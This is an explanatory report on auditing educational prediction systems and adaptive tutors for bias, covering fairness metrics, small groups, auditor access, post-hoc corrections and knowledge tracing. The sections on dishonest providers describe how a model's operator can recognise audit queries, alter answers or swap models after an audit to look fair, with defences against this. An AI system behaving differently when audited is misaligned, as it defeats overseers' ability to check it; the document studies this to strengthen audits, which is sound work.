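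Among students who graduated, the model wrongly predicted failure most often for Black and Hispanic students. Yet its predictions of failure were most often correct for Black students and least often correct for white students, so the conflict in the example of men and women also appears in real data. An admissions office that followed the model would have rejected about one in five of the Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate. An advising office that followed it would have overlooked most of the white and Asian students who didn't graduate. AERA's press release, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), mislabels the 33% and 28% as false negative rates.

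A later study relevant to advising, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), examined two models for community colleges, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion. Bias in either model would lead to fewer Black students near the cut-off getting extra support. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, because a model can flag more Black students overall and still overestimate the chances of those near the cut-off. The amount of bias also depended on where the cut-off was. According to the paper's abstract, the degree model was over five times as biased when "at risk" meant the bottom tenth of scores as when it meant the bottom half. The course model showed the reverse pattern. The bias arose partly because college records were less useful for predicting Black students' success, especially for new students.

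Gándara and colleagues also tested four corrections. Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups changed little. Altering inputs associated with race, such as native language, reduced the gaps somewhat, most clearly for Black students. The two methods that build fairness into training did better. One narrowed the gaps on all four of the study's measures, and the other narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in statistical parity. In their later summary, Gándara and Anahideh report that such methods cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%.

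That is a large improvement, but the second training method also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so a college should check this result on its own data before relying on it. The survey's students are also about forty now, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current applicants. Corrections worked less well on the knowledge tracing models of Dang and colleagues, who tried reweighting and training a model to keep a second model from identifying the student's group. Neither method noticeably changed ABROCA in any version that kept its accuracy. A vendor's contract may also not allow such corrections.

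### An exact audit of the wrong outcome

Gándara and colleagues counted everyone without a bachelor's degree as unsuccessful, which puts someone with a two-year degree and a good job in the same category as someone who failed every course. At a single college, "did not finish" can cover students who transferred to a university and may need no help, students who ran out of money and need a grant, and students who failed and need teaching.

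The mixture can hide a gap. Suppose the college in the example of men and women asked everyone who left for the reason.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transferred | 100, of whom 80 flagged | 30, of whom 10 flagged |
| Left and needed help | 200, of whom 130 flagged | 120, of whom 95 flagged |
| Missed, of all who left | 90 of 300 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Missed, of those who needed help | 70 of 200 (35%) | 25 of 120 (21%) |

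The audit correctly calculates perfect equality in the third row. But the college wanted to reach students who needed help, and it misses a much larger share of the men who needed help than of the women who did.

More data can make a risk model less useful when its label is wrong. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues studied the common habit of giving risk models every available variable. They argue that many risk models have too much data, and question whether the models predict what they are said to predict. In a college, distance to the nearest university might predict transfers very well. Adding it would make the model better at predicting who leaves and possibly worse at finding who needs help. Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice to use all the information that improves accuracy therefore holds only when the label is right.

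Some students have no outcome label. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) illustrates its methods with a public dataset on 4,424 students, and leaves out the 794 who had neither graduated nor dropped out so that there are only two outcomes. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a college that did the same would exclude 18% of its students from the audit, quite possibly those whose progress was slowest. At a minimum, an auditor should calculate the error rates under two or three definitions of success and publish them all.

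### What ABROCA hides

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, can be computed without choosing a cut-off because it covers all of them, including ones that no college would use. An ABROCA of 0.02 doesn't show which group the model serves worse. If advisors can see only the lowest-scoring fifth of students, a gap that appears only at other cut-offs is irrelevant to them, and ABROCA can be small even when the gap at the cut-off they use is serious.

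In Dang and colleagues' results on Eedi, the model with the largest ABROCA between poorer students and the rest had the smallest gaps of the four models in statistical parity and equalized odds at a 50% cut-off. The differences in equalized odds were tiny (0.089 against 0.090 to 0.092), but a college that looked only at statistical parity and equalized odds would have had no reason to avoid this model.

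Small samples inflate ABROCA and also make its intervals misleading. When Borchers and Baker simulated a fair model with 100 test cases, the middle 95% of ABROCA values started at 0.03. A researcher could therefore report with apparent confidence that bias exceeded 0.03 when there was none. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome was rare. Borchers then found that no standard statistical distribution fitted ABROCA's values, so the usual formulas for significance don't apply.

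The problem also occurs in real data. One of Dang and colleagues' models had an ABROCA of 0.004 for Open University students from deprived areas, but its 95% interval, 0.005 to 0.016, did not contain that estimate. Dang and colleagues relied instead on shuffling the group labels, which produced an ABROCA at least that large about 87% of the time.

Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests, because people often mistake a non-significant result for proof of fairness. This doesn't conflict with using a shuffling test for ABROCA, which is never negative, because they calculate intervals for differences that can be positive or negative, such as gaps in error rates. In their dropout data, the model missed 67.9% of the women who dropped out and 61.6% of the men. The interval for this 6.3-point gap ran from −2.8 to 15.3, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage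 for men to a large one for women.

### A group of 42 students

Suppose a college has 42 disabled students and 13 of them do not finish. The early warning system misses 5 of the 13, or 38%. Among the 300 other students who do not finish, it misses 90, or 30%.

The 95% interval for the 38% rate runs from 18% to 64%. The method Choi and colleagues recommend gives an interval for the gap between the two groups that runs from 13 points in disabled students' favour to 35 points against them. If the system had caught one more of the five, the rate would have been 31% and nobody would have suspected a problem. With the same two rates, the college would need about 200 disabled non-finishers, and so about 650 disabled students, for the gap's interval to exclude zero.

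The miss rates could not have matched exactly in any case, because 13 students allow only 14 possible rates and none of them is 30%. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that such counting effects distort common measures, especially when the groups differ greatly in size.

Choi and colleagues simulated a fair model and compared a group of 10 students with 990 others. In the middle 90% of runs, the gap in false positive rates ranged from 11.5 points in the small group's favour to 18.8 points against it. They warn that a college that tries to correct a chance gap could create a real one, possibly against the minority it meant to protect. With only 13 non-finishers, it would be more useful for staff to read their files and ask the five what happened.

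### Overlapping groups

Checking one trait at a time can hide a gap. Suppose a system fails to flag 20% of non-finishers among domestic women and among international men, but 40% among domestic men and among international women. If each of the four groups has the same number of non-finishers, the miss rate is 30% for women, men, domestic students and international students. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't capture combinations of traits or how students experience being flagged.

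The obvious remedy, checking every combination of groups, soon leaves too few students in each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, disability status and first-generation status make 40 combinations. A college with 2,000 students in its test data would have an average of 50 in each, only slightly more than the 42 above.

Merging groups, by contrast, can hide differences between them. When Gándara and colleagues merged Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one category, they could no longer see that some models treated Black students worse than Hispanic students. A sensible compromise is to choose, before the audit, a few combinations where students or staff already suspect a problem, and to publish only the number of students in each of the others.

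### Missing data and the EU's rule on sensitive data

An auditor who lacks group labels for some students can analyse the others, but those with labels may differ from those without. In the Eedi test data, students whose poverty status was recorded had answered about 170 questions each and got 58% right, compared with about 130 questions and 64% for students whose sex was recorded. The gap that Dang and colleagues found between poorer and better-off students may therefore not hold for the majority, whose poverty status is unknown.

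Gaps in the other records can also affect an audit. A third of the students in the federal survey had no answer about student-teacher relationships. Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, found that filling such gaps with estimates introduced bias when the test data followed the historical pattern. Dropping incomplete records avoids this, but it removes students who may differ from those who answered everything. An auditor should run the audit both ways and check whether the conclusion changes.

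In the EU, the law may also prevent auditors from computing a measure. Ethnicity, health and religion are special categories of personal data, which organisations generally may not process without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not, so a college can compare men and women much more easily than ethnic groups. Lewis Silkin explains that the amended AI Act permits the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias only where "strictly necessary". The permission covers providers of high-risk systems and, subject to strict safeguards, providers and deployers of other AI systems.

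Including deployers helps colleges, because most early warning systems probably fall outside the high-risk list and the college itself may want to test them. But permission to use such data doesn't help if the college never collected it. Small groups also make the legal test harder to meet, because a college can hardly argue that processing the ethnicity of 42 students is strictly necessary for a comparison that can't give a firm answer. Pooling records from several colleges would make the comparison more informative, but it would also give more people access to sensitive data.

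## What auditors need to see, and what institutions can correct

A college may know which group every student belongs to but still have little access to the system it wants to audit. It may have only a list of flagged students, or it may also have access to their outcomes, the model and the people who built it. This access limits what an auditor can find out and what the college can do about a gap between groups.

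### Five levels of access

| What the auditor sees | What an audit can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Flag rates by group; whether changing a name changes the answer | Whether the predictions were right |
| Outputs with outcomes | Error rates and calibration by group | What caused a gap |
| A replica | Roughly what errors a system of this type makes, and what happens when an input is removed | Whether the live system does the same |
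| The model itself | Which inputs drive the predictions | What staff do with the predictions |
| The organisation's records and staff | Why the designers chose these inputs and this outcome, and who acts on a flag | Error rates, unless the auditor also has data |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to see the outputs of the system they are auditing, because these are concrete evidence about that specific system. Outputs were enough for Common Sense Media's test of behaviour plans, in which only the names changed. An audit of an early warning system needs more, because the rate at which the system flags students does not show which students needed help.

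Access to the model itself is often called white-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain that it lets an auditor interpret a model more thoroughly and retrain it. For instance, an auditor could retrain an early warning system without students' ages and check whether it still missed older students. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and the provider's own tests, which helps an auditor decide where to look. It says auditors should publish which kind of access they had, because a finding of no bias is much weaker evidence when the auditor saw only outputs.

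### How incomplete data misleads an auditor

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much poor data degrade an audit. They trained one model to predict reoffending among about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health coverage among about 222,000 low-income New Yorkers. They audited each model by race, first with complete data and then with worse data.

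Plain counts worked well. An auditor can calculate error rates from one table per group, like the one for 1,000 students, without individual records. Adding random noise to the counts to protect privacy rarely changed the conclusion unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. A college could therefore publish such tables every year at little risk to its students. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it examined the algorithm used to detect childcare benefit fraud, but the tables still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

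Individual records allow a more detailed audit but also more mistakes. With a true gap of 7 percentage points in the parole data, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. With 500 people, a quarter of samples did. When the auditor had to run the model on data that lacked an important input, large gaps looked smaller than they were. An auditor who doesn't know the full list of inputs can't tell that one is missing.

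Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) performed worst. Every generator Zaccour and colleagues tried understated the gaps, and one showed almost no gap regardless of the true size. This is worrying because synthetic data is one of the few substitutes left to vendors under the American contract standard that bars them from benchmarking on student data.

Replicas gave reliable results when the auditor had enough data. The auditor has to use most of the records to rebuild the model, so the parole audit would have needed about 160% more records to be as reliable as one that used the model's real predictions. Zaccour and colleagues also assumed that the auditor knew the type of model and its settings. Auditors of college systems usually know less, so their replicas are more useful for identifying kinds of error to look for than for estimating exact rates.

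### Why colleges see so little

A college that buys an early warning system usually has the scores and, after a few years, the outcomes. It can calculate error rates from these without the vendor's help, but further auditing is difficult.

*Fairness Theatre* describes two ways colleges buy predictions. Some buy a finished product, such as EAB Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, and have no part in building the model. Others, like the Ontario college, buy a platform for automated machine learning (AutoML), such as DataRobot or H2O.ai. Vendor contracts generally forbid the college to inspect or modify the model, and vendors can refuse to answer questions about its design by claiming trade secrecy. AI features also reach public institutions through cheap subscriptions, donations and updates to existing software, which may never trigger a review. Even a contractual right to audit often achieves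 little if the vendor won't cooperate or nobody at the college can interpret what the vendor provides.

The Ontario college's analysts could see little of how their model was built. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) reports similar complaints from users of AutoML platforms, who said they got few measures of performance and little view of the process. One team checked its new results by scoring the same cases with an older model it trusted and seeing whether the results were close enough. This catches gross errors, but it won't reveal a problem if both models miss the same students. The study suggests that providers may think ordinary users don't need to see the process, since understanding it takes expertise.

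The people who act on the scores know the least about them. McConvey and Guha found that even advisors with long experience of similar decisions couldn't tell from the output why a student was at risk, so they didn't know what help to offer.

### Six corrections to a sealed model

Researchers often recommend that institutions in this position leave the model alone and adjust its predictions afterwards. McConvey and colleagues tested this advice on their copy of the Ontario college's system, which was built from 168,550 student records. None of the corrections they tested involved inspecting or retraining the copy. They set up each correction on one part of the data and measured the results on the 42,138 students they had held back. Before correction, the copy flagged about 8% to 25% of students in each group, roughly as many as the college's advisors could handle.

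They tested six methods, and applied each separately to age, gender and residency (domestic or international):

- GetFair searches for a single cut-off for all students that gives the best mix of fairness and accuracy.
- Decoupled classifiers adjust the scores of each group with a separate small model, which borrows data from larger groups when a group is small.
- Reject option changes only uncertain predictions, here those with a 40% to 60% chance of success. Students in the group it treats as deprived get a prediction of success, and all others get a flag.
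- Modification with bias scores (MBS) gives each prediction a score for bias and reverses those above a threshold, which it chooses to meet a fairness target at the least cost in accuracy.
- Bias mitigation uses a substitute model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group. It then replaces the predictions that seem most biased against the group it treats as disadvantaged.
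- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) gives each group its own cut-off so that the same share of every group is predicted to succeed. The researchers set that share at 50%.

A seventh method proved unusable. It could handle only two groups at a time, and a single comparison of domestic and international students would have taken months of computing.

The table gives the results for women when the methods tried to correct for gender. "Missed" is again the false positive rate.

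| | True positive rate | Missed | Flagged | Predictions changed, all students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 96.6% | 56.1% | 12.2% | |
| GetFair | 97.7% | 60.9% | 10.3% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 96.6% | 56.1% | 12.2% | 0 |
| Reject option | 94.1% | 49.6% | 15.5% | 1,688 |
| MBS | 99.8% | 83.7% | 3.7% | 4,842 |
| Bias mitigation | 96.6% | 56.1% | 12.2% | 0 |
| GBCP | 59.3% | 12.1% | 50.9% | 14,329 |

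Only GBCP came close to statistical parity. It missed far fewer struggling women, but it flagged about four in ten of the women who went on to succeed. It flagged half of all students. At that rate, a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students would have to give each advisor about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

However, much of that result is due to the 50% target. Before correction, the system predicted success for 82% of students. A target of 82% would have equalized the groups with about the same total number of flags, and would probably have done much less damage. The experiment is better evidence against careless targets than against equal rates in general.

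### Corrections driven by very small groups

MBS went wrong in the opposite direction. It brought the groups' true positive rates within 5 points of each other, as intended, but did so by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%.

Women and men were already within 5 points of each other, at 96.6% and 93.1%. The group outside the limit was "unknown gender", which combines non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing data. The test included 42 students from this group. The published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded and that the system recognised 12 of those 18. So the method probably changed thousands of predictions because of a gap measured on very few students.

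Reject option had a similar problem. It treated the smallest group as deprived, so it moved four students of unknown gender off the list and added about 1,680 women and men. For the women and men, it only raised the cut-off from 50% to 60%. This reduced the number of struggling students the system missed, but a college could do the same by raising the cut-off itself, without a fairness method.

### Which group a correction favours

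For residency, the rule about group size led reject option and bias mitigation to treat international students as disadvantaged because there are fewer of them than domestic students. But the system already predicted success for 92% of international students and only 76% of domestic students. Reject option widened this gap by about 5 points and bias mitigation by 4.

Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all from "at risk" to "will succeed" and all for international students. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. The published rates imply that roughly 580 of the 706 changed predictions were for students who did not succeed.

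McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to treat the group with fewer predictions of success as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation no longer had any effect. Reject option now favoured domestic students and roughly halved the gap, but it missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

This shows a more basic problem than the group-size rule. Both methods "favour" a group by predicting success for more of its members. That makes sense for a loan or a university place, but in an early warning system it takes students off the list for help. A college that wants to correct such a system has to define being flagged as the favourable outcome, or the correction will disadvantage the group it is meant to protect.

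### Fairness theatre

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the figures on a college's dashboard look fair while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The term doesn't imply deliberate deception, and it excludes methods that change almost nothing, such as decoupled classifiers, because these don't make the dashboard look fairer. Their clearest example is MBS, which nearly equalized true positive rates by hiding struggling students from advisors.

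The idea is useful because a college can check for it before accepting a correction. It can count how many struggling students in each group would drop off the list and how many successful ones would join it. These counts would have shown the problem with both MBS and GBCP.

The experiment covers one college and a copy of its system. The researchers expect the general patterns to carry over to other purchased systems, but not the exact rates. They wrote their own versions of the six methods and had to adapt some of them, so the group-size rule is a fault of these versions and not necessarily of the originals. As in the Centennial audit, they had no data on race or disability and no record of who had received help, so some students may count as successes because an earlier warning worked.

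Even without access to the model, a college controls the cut-off, the number of advisors and whom they contact. If an audit finds that the system misses older students, advisors can contact some of them regardless of their scores.

### Fairer methods on Texas test data

Stinar and Bosch (2022) had found unintended effects earlier in *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, where they had full control of their models. They predicted who would pass Texas's state tests, using records of over five million students from 2012 to 2019. They combined three types of model with four corrections, two applied to the training data and two to the finished predictions.

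The corrections improved the fairness measures by 22% on average, but the results varied widely. For one model, giving some students more weight in training cut the gap in predicted pass rates from 62 points to 11. For another, a correction aimed at equalized odds raised the gap from 11 points to 48. The models were weak predictors even before correction, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.62, and seven of the twelve corrected versions scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

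Some corrections also changed how students were classified. One edited the training data to hide group differences, and some students recorded as female ended up in the Asian group. Others switched students between pass and fail to balance error rates. Stinar and Bosch warn that support could then go to students who don't need it and miss those who do.

The data were unusually poor for this purpose because each record gave at most one demographic fact about a student, such as sex or race. The Ontario copy predicted much better, with an AUC of 0.86, and most corrections barely changed its accuracy. Across the studies, a better fairness score did not reliably mean that the right students would get help. The methods that Gándara and colleagues applied during training have produced the best results for students so far, but a college can't use them without access to the model's internals.

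### Looking fair only to the auditor

A dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's test cases and change its answers to those alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats answers to an auditor's queries as faithful to how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the provider can't do this. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance.

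It takes few changes. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that to pass a test of statistical parity, a provider must change at least

$$m = (|d| - \varepsilon) \times n_{\min}$$

answers, where $d$ is the true gap, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the auditor allows, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the sample. If a sample has 200 students from each group and the gap is 10 points over the limit, that is 20 answers out of 400. If the smaller group has only 40 students, it is four. Small groups are therefore the easiest to fake as well as the hardest to measure.

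The known cases come from social media. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them than the public did.

A vendor has little chance to tailor its output to an audit when a college examines flags its advisors have already received, because the vendor issued them before anyone chose a sample. The risk is greater when an evaluator sends test cases to a product before a purchase, as in Knox's proposed test with paired essays. If the essays are public, a vendor can prepare for them.

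### Defences against a dishonest provider

The simplest defence is to test without warning. An auditor can collect answers through ordinary accounts, mix the same cases into the official audit and compare the results. If the provider changed 20 of 400 answers and the auditor had 20 such cases that the provider didn't recognise, the auditor would have a 64% chance of catching at least one change. If the provider changed only two answers, the chance would be about 10%. The method suits risk scores better than chatbots, whose answers vary between attempts even without tampering.

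Godinot and colleagues propose requiring the provider to answer many more cases than the auditor will check. The auditor then retrieves a few of the answers using an encryption technique that hides from the provider which ones were retrieved. A provider that wants to cheat can't falsify only those answers, so it has to falsify many more and is more likely to be caught.

An auditor can also check answers against prior knowledge, such as private records with known outcomes. A provider that alters answers to look fair will usually make them less accurate, so too many errors are suspicious. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that this check fails if the provider knows what the auditor knows, because it can then pick answers that look both fair and accurate. In their experiments, a provider could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Larger samples prevented this in only one of the four cases tested,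 an easy task in which unaltered answers contain few errors. Predicting who will finish college is much harder, and even unaltered predictions are wrong for many students, so false answers would be difficult to spot.

Cryptographic proofs require less trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved a fairness measure for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a protocol for also proving that the certified model is the one answering users and that it was fair on their actual queries. Such proofs could let vendors be audited without revealing trade secrets. But the provider has to agree to run the proof, and even a small language-model tutor has billions of parameters, far more than the model in *FairZK*.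 A proof also covers only the chosen measure, so it could certify equal error rates for an outcome that has little to do with whether students need help.

A provider may also pass an audit honestly and then switch models. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how unfair the new model could be if it gave the same answers as the old one on every case the auditor had checked. Suppose the old model predicts success for 800 of 1,000 women and 700 of 1,000 men. Even if the auditor checks the 300 most useful cases, the gap could grow from 10 percentage points to 70 after the switch. This worst case assumes a provider intent on discriminating. Verma and colleagues found smaller changes with ordinary models, including some trained on student data. Larger samples left less room for these changes but did not rule them out.

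All these defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the provider, which is plausible when the provider chooses and pays the auditor. It proposes that several auditors report over many rounds so that the honest ones can check each new report against the record.

### Audits without the provider's help

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by auditing a system without asking its provider for anything. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes seven methods, and their usefulness in education depends on whether the public can access the system.

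| Method | How it works | Where it could work in education |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code audit | Read published source code and training data | Open-source tutors and graders |
| Scraping | Send many queries and record the answers | Chatbots and teacher tools |
| Sock puppets | Create invented users with different traits | Tutors that adapt to a student |
| Crowdsourcing | Ask real users to donate their data | Tutors and study platforms |
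| Experimental user audit | Have real people follow a script | Exam surveillance, for example with disabled students |
| Comparative output audit | Compare predictions with what happened | Early warning and admissions systems |
| Ethnographic audit | Interview and observe the people affected | Any system |

Common Sense Media's test of behaviour plans was close to scraping. An early warning system is harder to test this way because it has no public page where anyone can type a query. The closest model for auditing one is Eticas Foundation's audit of VioGén, which Spanish authorities use to estimate the danger to victims of gender-based violence. Eticas couldn't get the system's database, so it used public records of homicide victims and worked with a charity that interviewed women the system had assessed. A student union could do something similar by collecting risk scores from members who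 had obtained their own records, though volunteers might not be typical of all students.

Outsiders can also build a replica of a system. In 2023, La Quadrature du Net rebuilt the fraud score used by France's family allowance fund and tested it on invented but typical claimants. This method can show that a formula treats some people more harshly, but not how many real people it affects.

The legal risks are greatest for the methods that work best on commercial products. Automated scraping and fake accounts may break a site's terms of service and, in some countries, the law. Eticas Foundation advises auditors to check this before they start, and some audits turn out not to be feasible. Companies also threaten researchers. Zaccour and colleagues report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, abandoned its study of Instagram's algorithm under pressure from Meta.

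Public bodies can be just as secretive. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. The British government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 but never released further details. Freedom of information laws sometimes help. ProPublica got the COMPAS scores through a public records request, and other researchers obtained data on an American immigration risk tool through court orders.

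In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it does not cover a college's risk scores. A researcher who wants those scores needs the college's consent, a successful records request or a court order.

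## Auditing a sequence of teaching decisions

An auditor with full access to an adaptive tutor can still miss unfair treatment. The auditor could check every exercise the tutor assigned and find no difference between groups at any step, yet overlook that some students finished the course far behind the others. Small shortfalls add up, and each of the tutor's choices affects what data it has for the next one.

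### A tutor that gives everyone the same practice

Suppose a tutor ignores students' answers. Each exercise gives a student who hasn't yet learned a skill the same chance, $r$, of learning it. After $n$ exercises, the chance that the student has learned it is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

For the average student, $r$ is 0.2. The tutor stops practice once an average student would have at least a 95% chance of having learned the skill, which takes 14 exercises. By then, students who learn at a rate of 0.1 have a 77% chance, and students who learn at 0.3 have a 99% chance. The slower students would have needed 29 exercises to reach 95%, and the faster ones only 9.

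An auditor who compared what the tutor offered each group would find no gap, because everyone got 14 exercises. The gap in learning also grows if later skills depend on earlier ones. In a course of ten skills, each requiring the one before, the slower students would learn about 3 on average and the faster students 9.6.

The tutor's records wouldn't reveal the problem either. The tutor never sets a fifteenth exercise, so it has no data on how much one would have helped. Similarly, an adaptive tutor that underestimates a student and sets only easy problems never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

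### How knowledge tracing adapts to answers

Most adaptive tutors do take account of answers, through knowledge tracing. The most common version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. It uses four probabilities: that the student knew the skill at the start, that the student learns it during an exercise ($T$), that a student who doesn't know it guesses correctly ($G$), and that a student who knows it slips and answers wrongly ($S$). If the current estimate that the student knows the skill is $P$, a correct answer changes it to

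$$P' = \frac{P(1-S)}{P(1-S) + (1-P)G}$$

The tutor then adds the chance that the student learned the skill during the exercise, which gives $P' + (1-P')T$. With a starting estimate of 50%, guess and slip rates of 20% each, and a learning rate of 10%, a correct answer raises the estimate to 82% and a wrong one lowers it to 28%. The tutor usually moves the student on when the estimate passes 95%.

Adaptive practice is much fairer than fixed practice, but Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, found two conditions under which it still favours faster learners. The first is that the tutor uses one model for everybody. They simulated slower students with a learning rate of 0.05 and faster ones with 0.3, and fitted a single model to a mixed sample. The fitted learning rate was 0.096, which suits neither group. They then simulated teaching 5,000 students of each kind under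 several stopping rules.

| Stopping rule | Slower: moved on without learning | Faster: moved on without learning | Slower: unneeded exercises | Faster: unneeded exercises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

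A tutor that ignored answers would have had to set about 46 unneeded exercises per student to get a gap as small as the shared model's. Even that gap is a concern in a long course, because over 20 unrelated skills, about two-thirds of the slower students would miss at least one, compared with 6% of the faster students.

The rule of three correct answers in a row, which the learning platform ASSISTments has used, contains no explicit model but has the same flaw. A slower student in this simulation needs 20 exercises on average to learn the skill, and so has many chances to guess three correct answers in a row before then, while a faster student needs only about three exercises. Requiring a longer run of correct answers helps, but also gives everyone more unneeded practice. A longer run may not be enough with real students. Khan Academy once required ten in a row and found that students who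 had taken longer to reach ten were still more likely to get the next question wrong.

The second condition is that the model is wrong about how students learn. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who learned a skill gradually rather than all at once. When the shared model classified students as having mastered the skill, the slower learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and the faster learners 60%. Fitting a separate model to each group left the same 11-point gap. Both groups reached about 95% with a model that assumed gradual improvement and estimated each student's learning rate during practice.

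All these students are simulated, and "slower learner" is not a protected group. Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that speed could stand in for disadvantages such as earlier poor teaching, but an auditor would have to show that it does at a particular school. The same basic pattern also appeared among real students. Corbett and Anderson, who invented knowledge tracing, reported in 1994 that their tutor gave weaker students less practice than they needed. Even after they adjusted the tutor to individual students, weaker students tended to score lower on the final test, although the tutor had estimated that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

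### Equal accuracy and unequal teaching

An auditor who checks whether a tutor predicts answers equally well for each group can pick the wrong tutor. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) gives an example with two simulated groups of students who had to learn 20 skills. Group 1 learned slowly and often guessed correctly, while group 2 learned faster and guessed less.

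| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Shared model with equal accuracy** | | |
| AUC | 0.672 | 0.673 |
| Skills learned | 29% | 75% |
| Exercises | 61 | 64 |
| **Correct model for each group** | | |
| AUC | 0.739 | 0.671 |
| Skills learned | 96% | 96% |
| Exercises | 308 | 105 |

The shared model set students' chance of learning a skill from each exercise at 65%, so it stopped after about three exercises per skill. Tschiatschek and colleagues chose its parameters to illustrate the problem, and a model fitted to real data would probably not be this bad. Still, the example proves that equal AUCs don't guarantee equal teaching, and suggests auditors should be wary of approving a tutor based on ABROCA alone.

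Their remedy is a tutor that starts with an uncertain estimate of how fast a student learns and updates it after every answer. In Doroudi and Brunskill's setting of slower and faster learners, it taught both groups about 97% of 20 skills. With only one skill to teach, it had less opportunity to refine its estimate for each student and did little better than a shared model. A tutor that adapts like this may therefore be least fair at the beginning of a course.

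The differences are less dramatic in real tutoring data. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied MATHia, a mathematics tutor for American middle and high schools that has over 500,000 users. Using data on 8,549 students from one district, they compared the quarter with the lowest estimated reading ability with everyone else. In 2021–22, the weaker readers answered correctly on the first try 68.7% of the time, and the knowledge-tracing model predicted 70.8%. The others did so 77.6% of the time, and the model predicted 75.2%. The model therefore slightly overestimated the weaker readers' performance and slightly underestimated that of the rest, the pattern Corbett and Anderson had described.

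The averages hid larger differences on individual skills. The model predicted lower mastery for weaker readers on 36 of the 50 skills, with a difference of 26 percentage points on applying exponents. Reweighting the training data barely changed this. Stinar and colleagues call these differences bias against weaker readers, which is debatable because a tutor that predicts lower mastery sets more practice, and a student who hasn't learned the skill needs that practice. Overestimating mastery is more harmful, because the tutor then moves the student on too soon. An auditor can find that error only by comparing predicted with actual success for each skill.

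### What to measure in a planning model

There are four things an auditor can compare between groups. The table applies them to the simplified tutor that sets everyone 14 exercises.

| Measure | Slower students | Faster students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions offered: exercises set | 14 | 14 |
| Time to mastery: exercises until half the group has learned the skill | 7 | 2 |
| Final learning: share who have learned the skill when practice stops | 77% | 99% |
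| Benefit compared with another policy: gain in final learning from setting 20 exercises | 11 points | 0.6 points |

Comparing actions is easiest because the tutor's logs record them. The auditor can check whether the tutor gives the same kind of task to students in the same state, meaning students about whom it has the same information. But the state includes the tutor's estimate of what a student knows. If that estimate is too low for students who read slowly, the tutor will give them the same tasks as students who are weaker at math, and the comparison will show no gap.

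Auditors should measure final learning with a test that the tutor doesn't control. The tutor's own mastery estimates can't serve as evidence, since Corbett and Anderson's tutor rated nearly everyone as having mastered the material. Time to mastery should include students who never reach mastery, because leaving them out makes a tutor that stops teaching slow students look fast.

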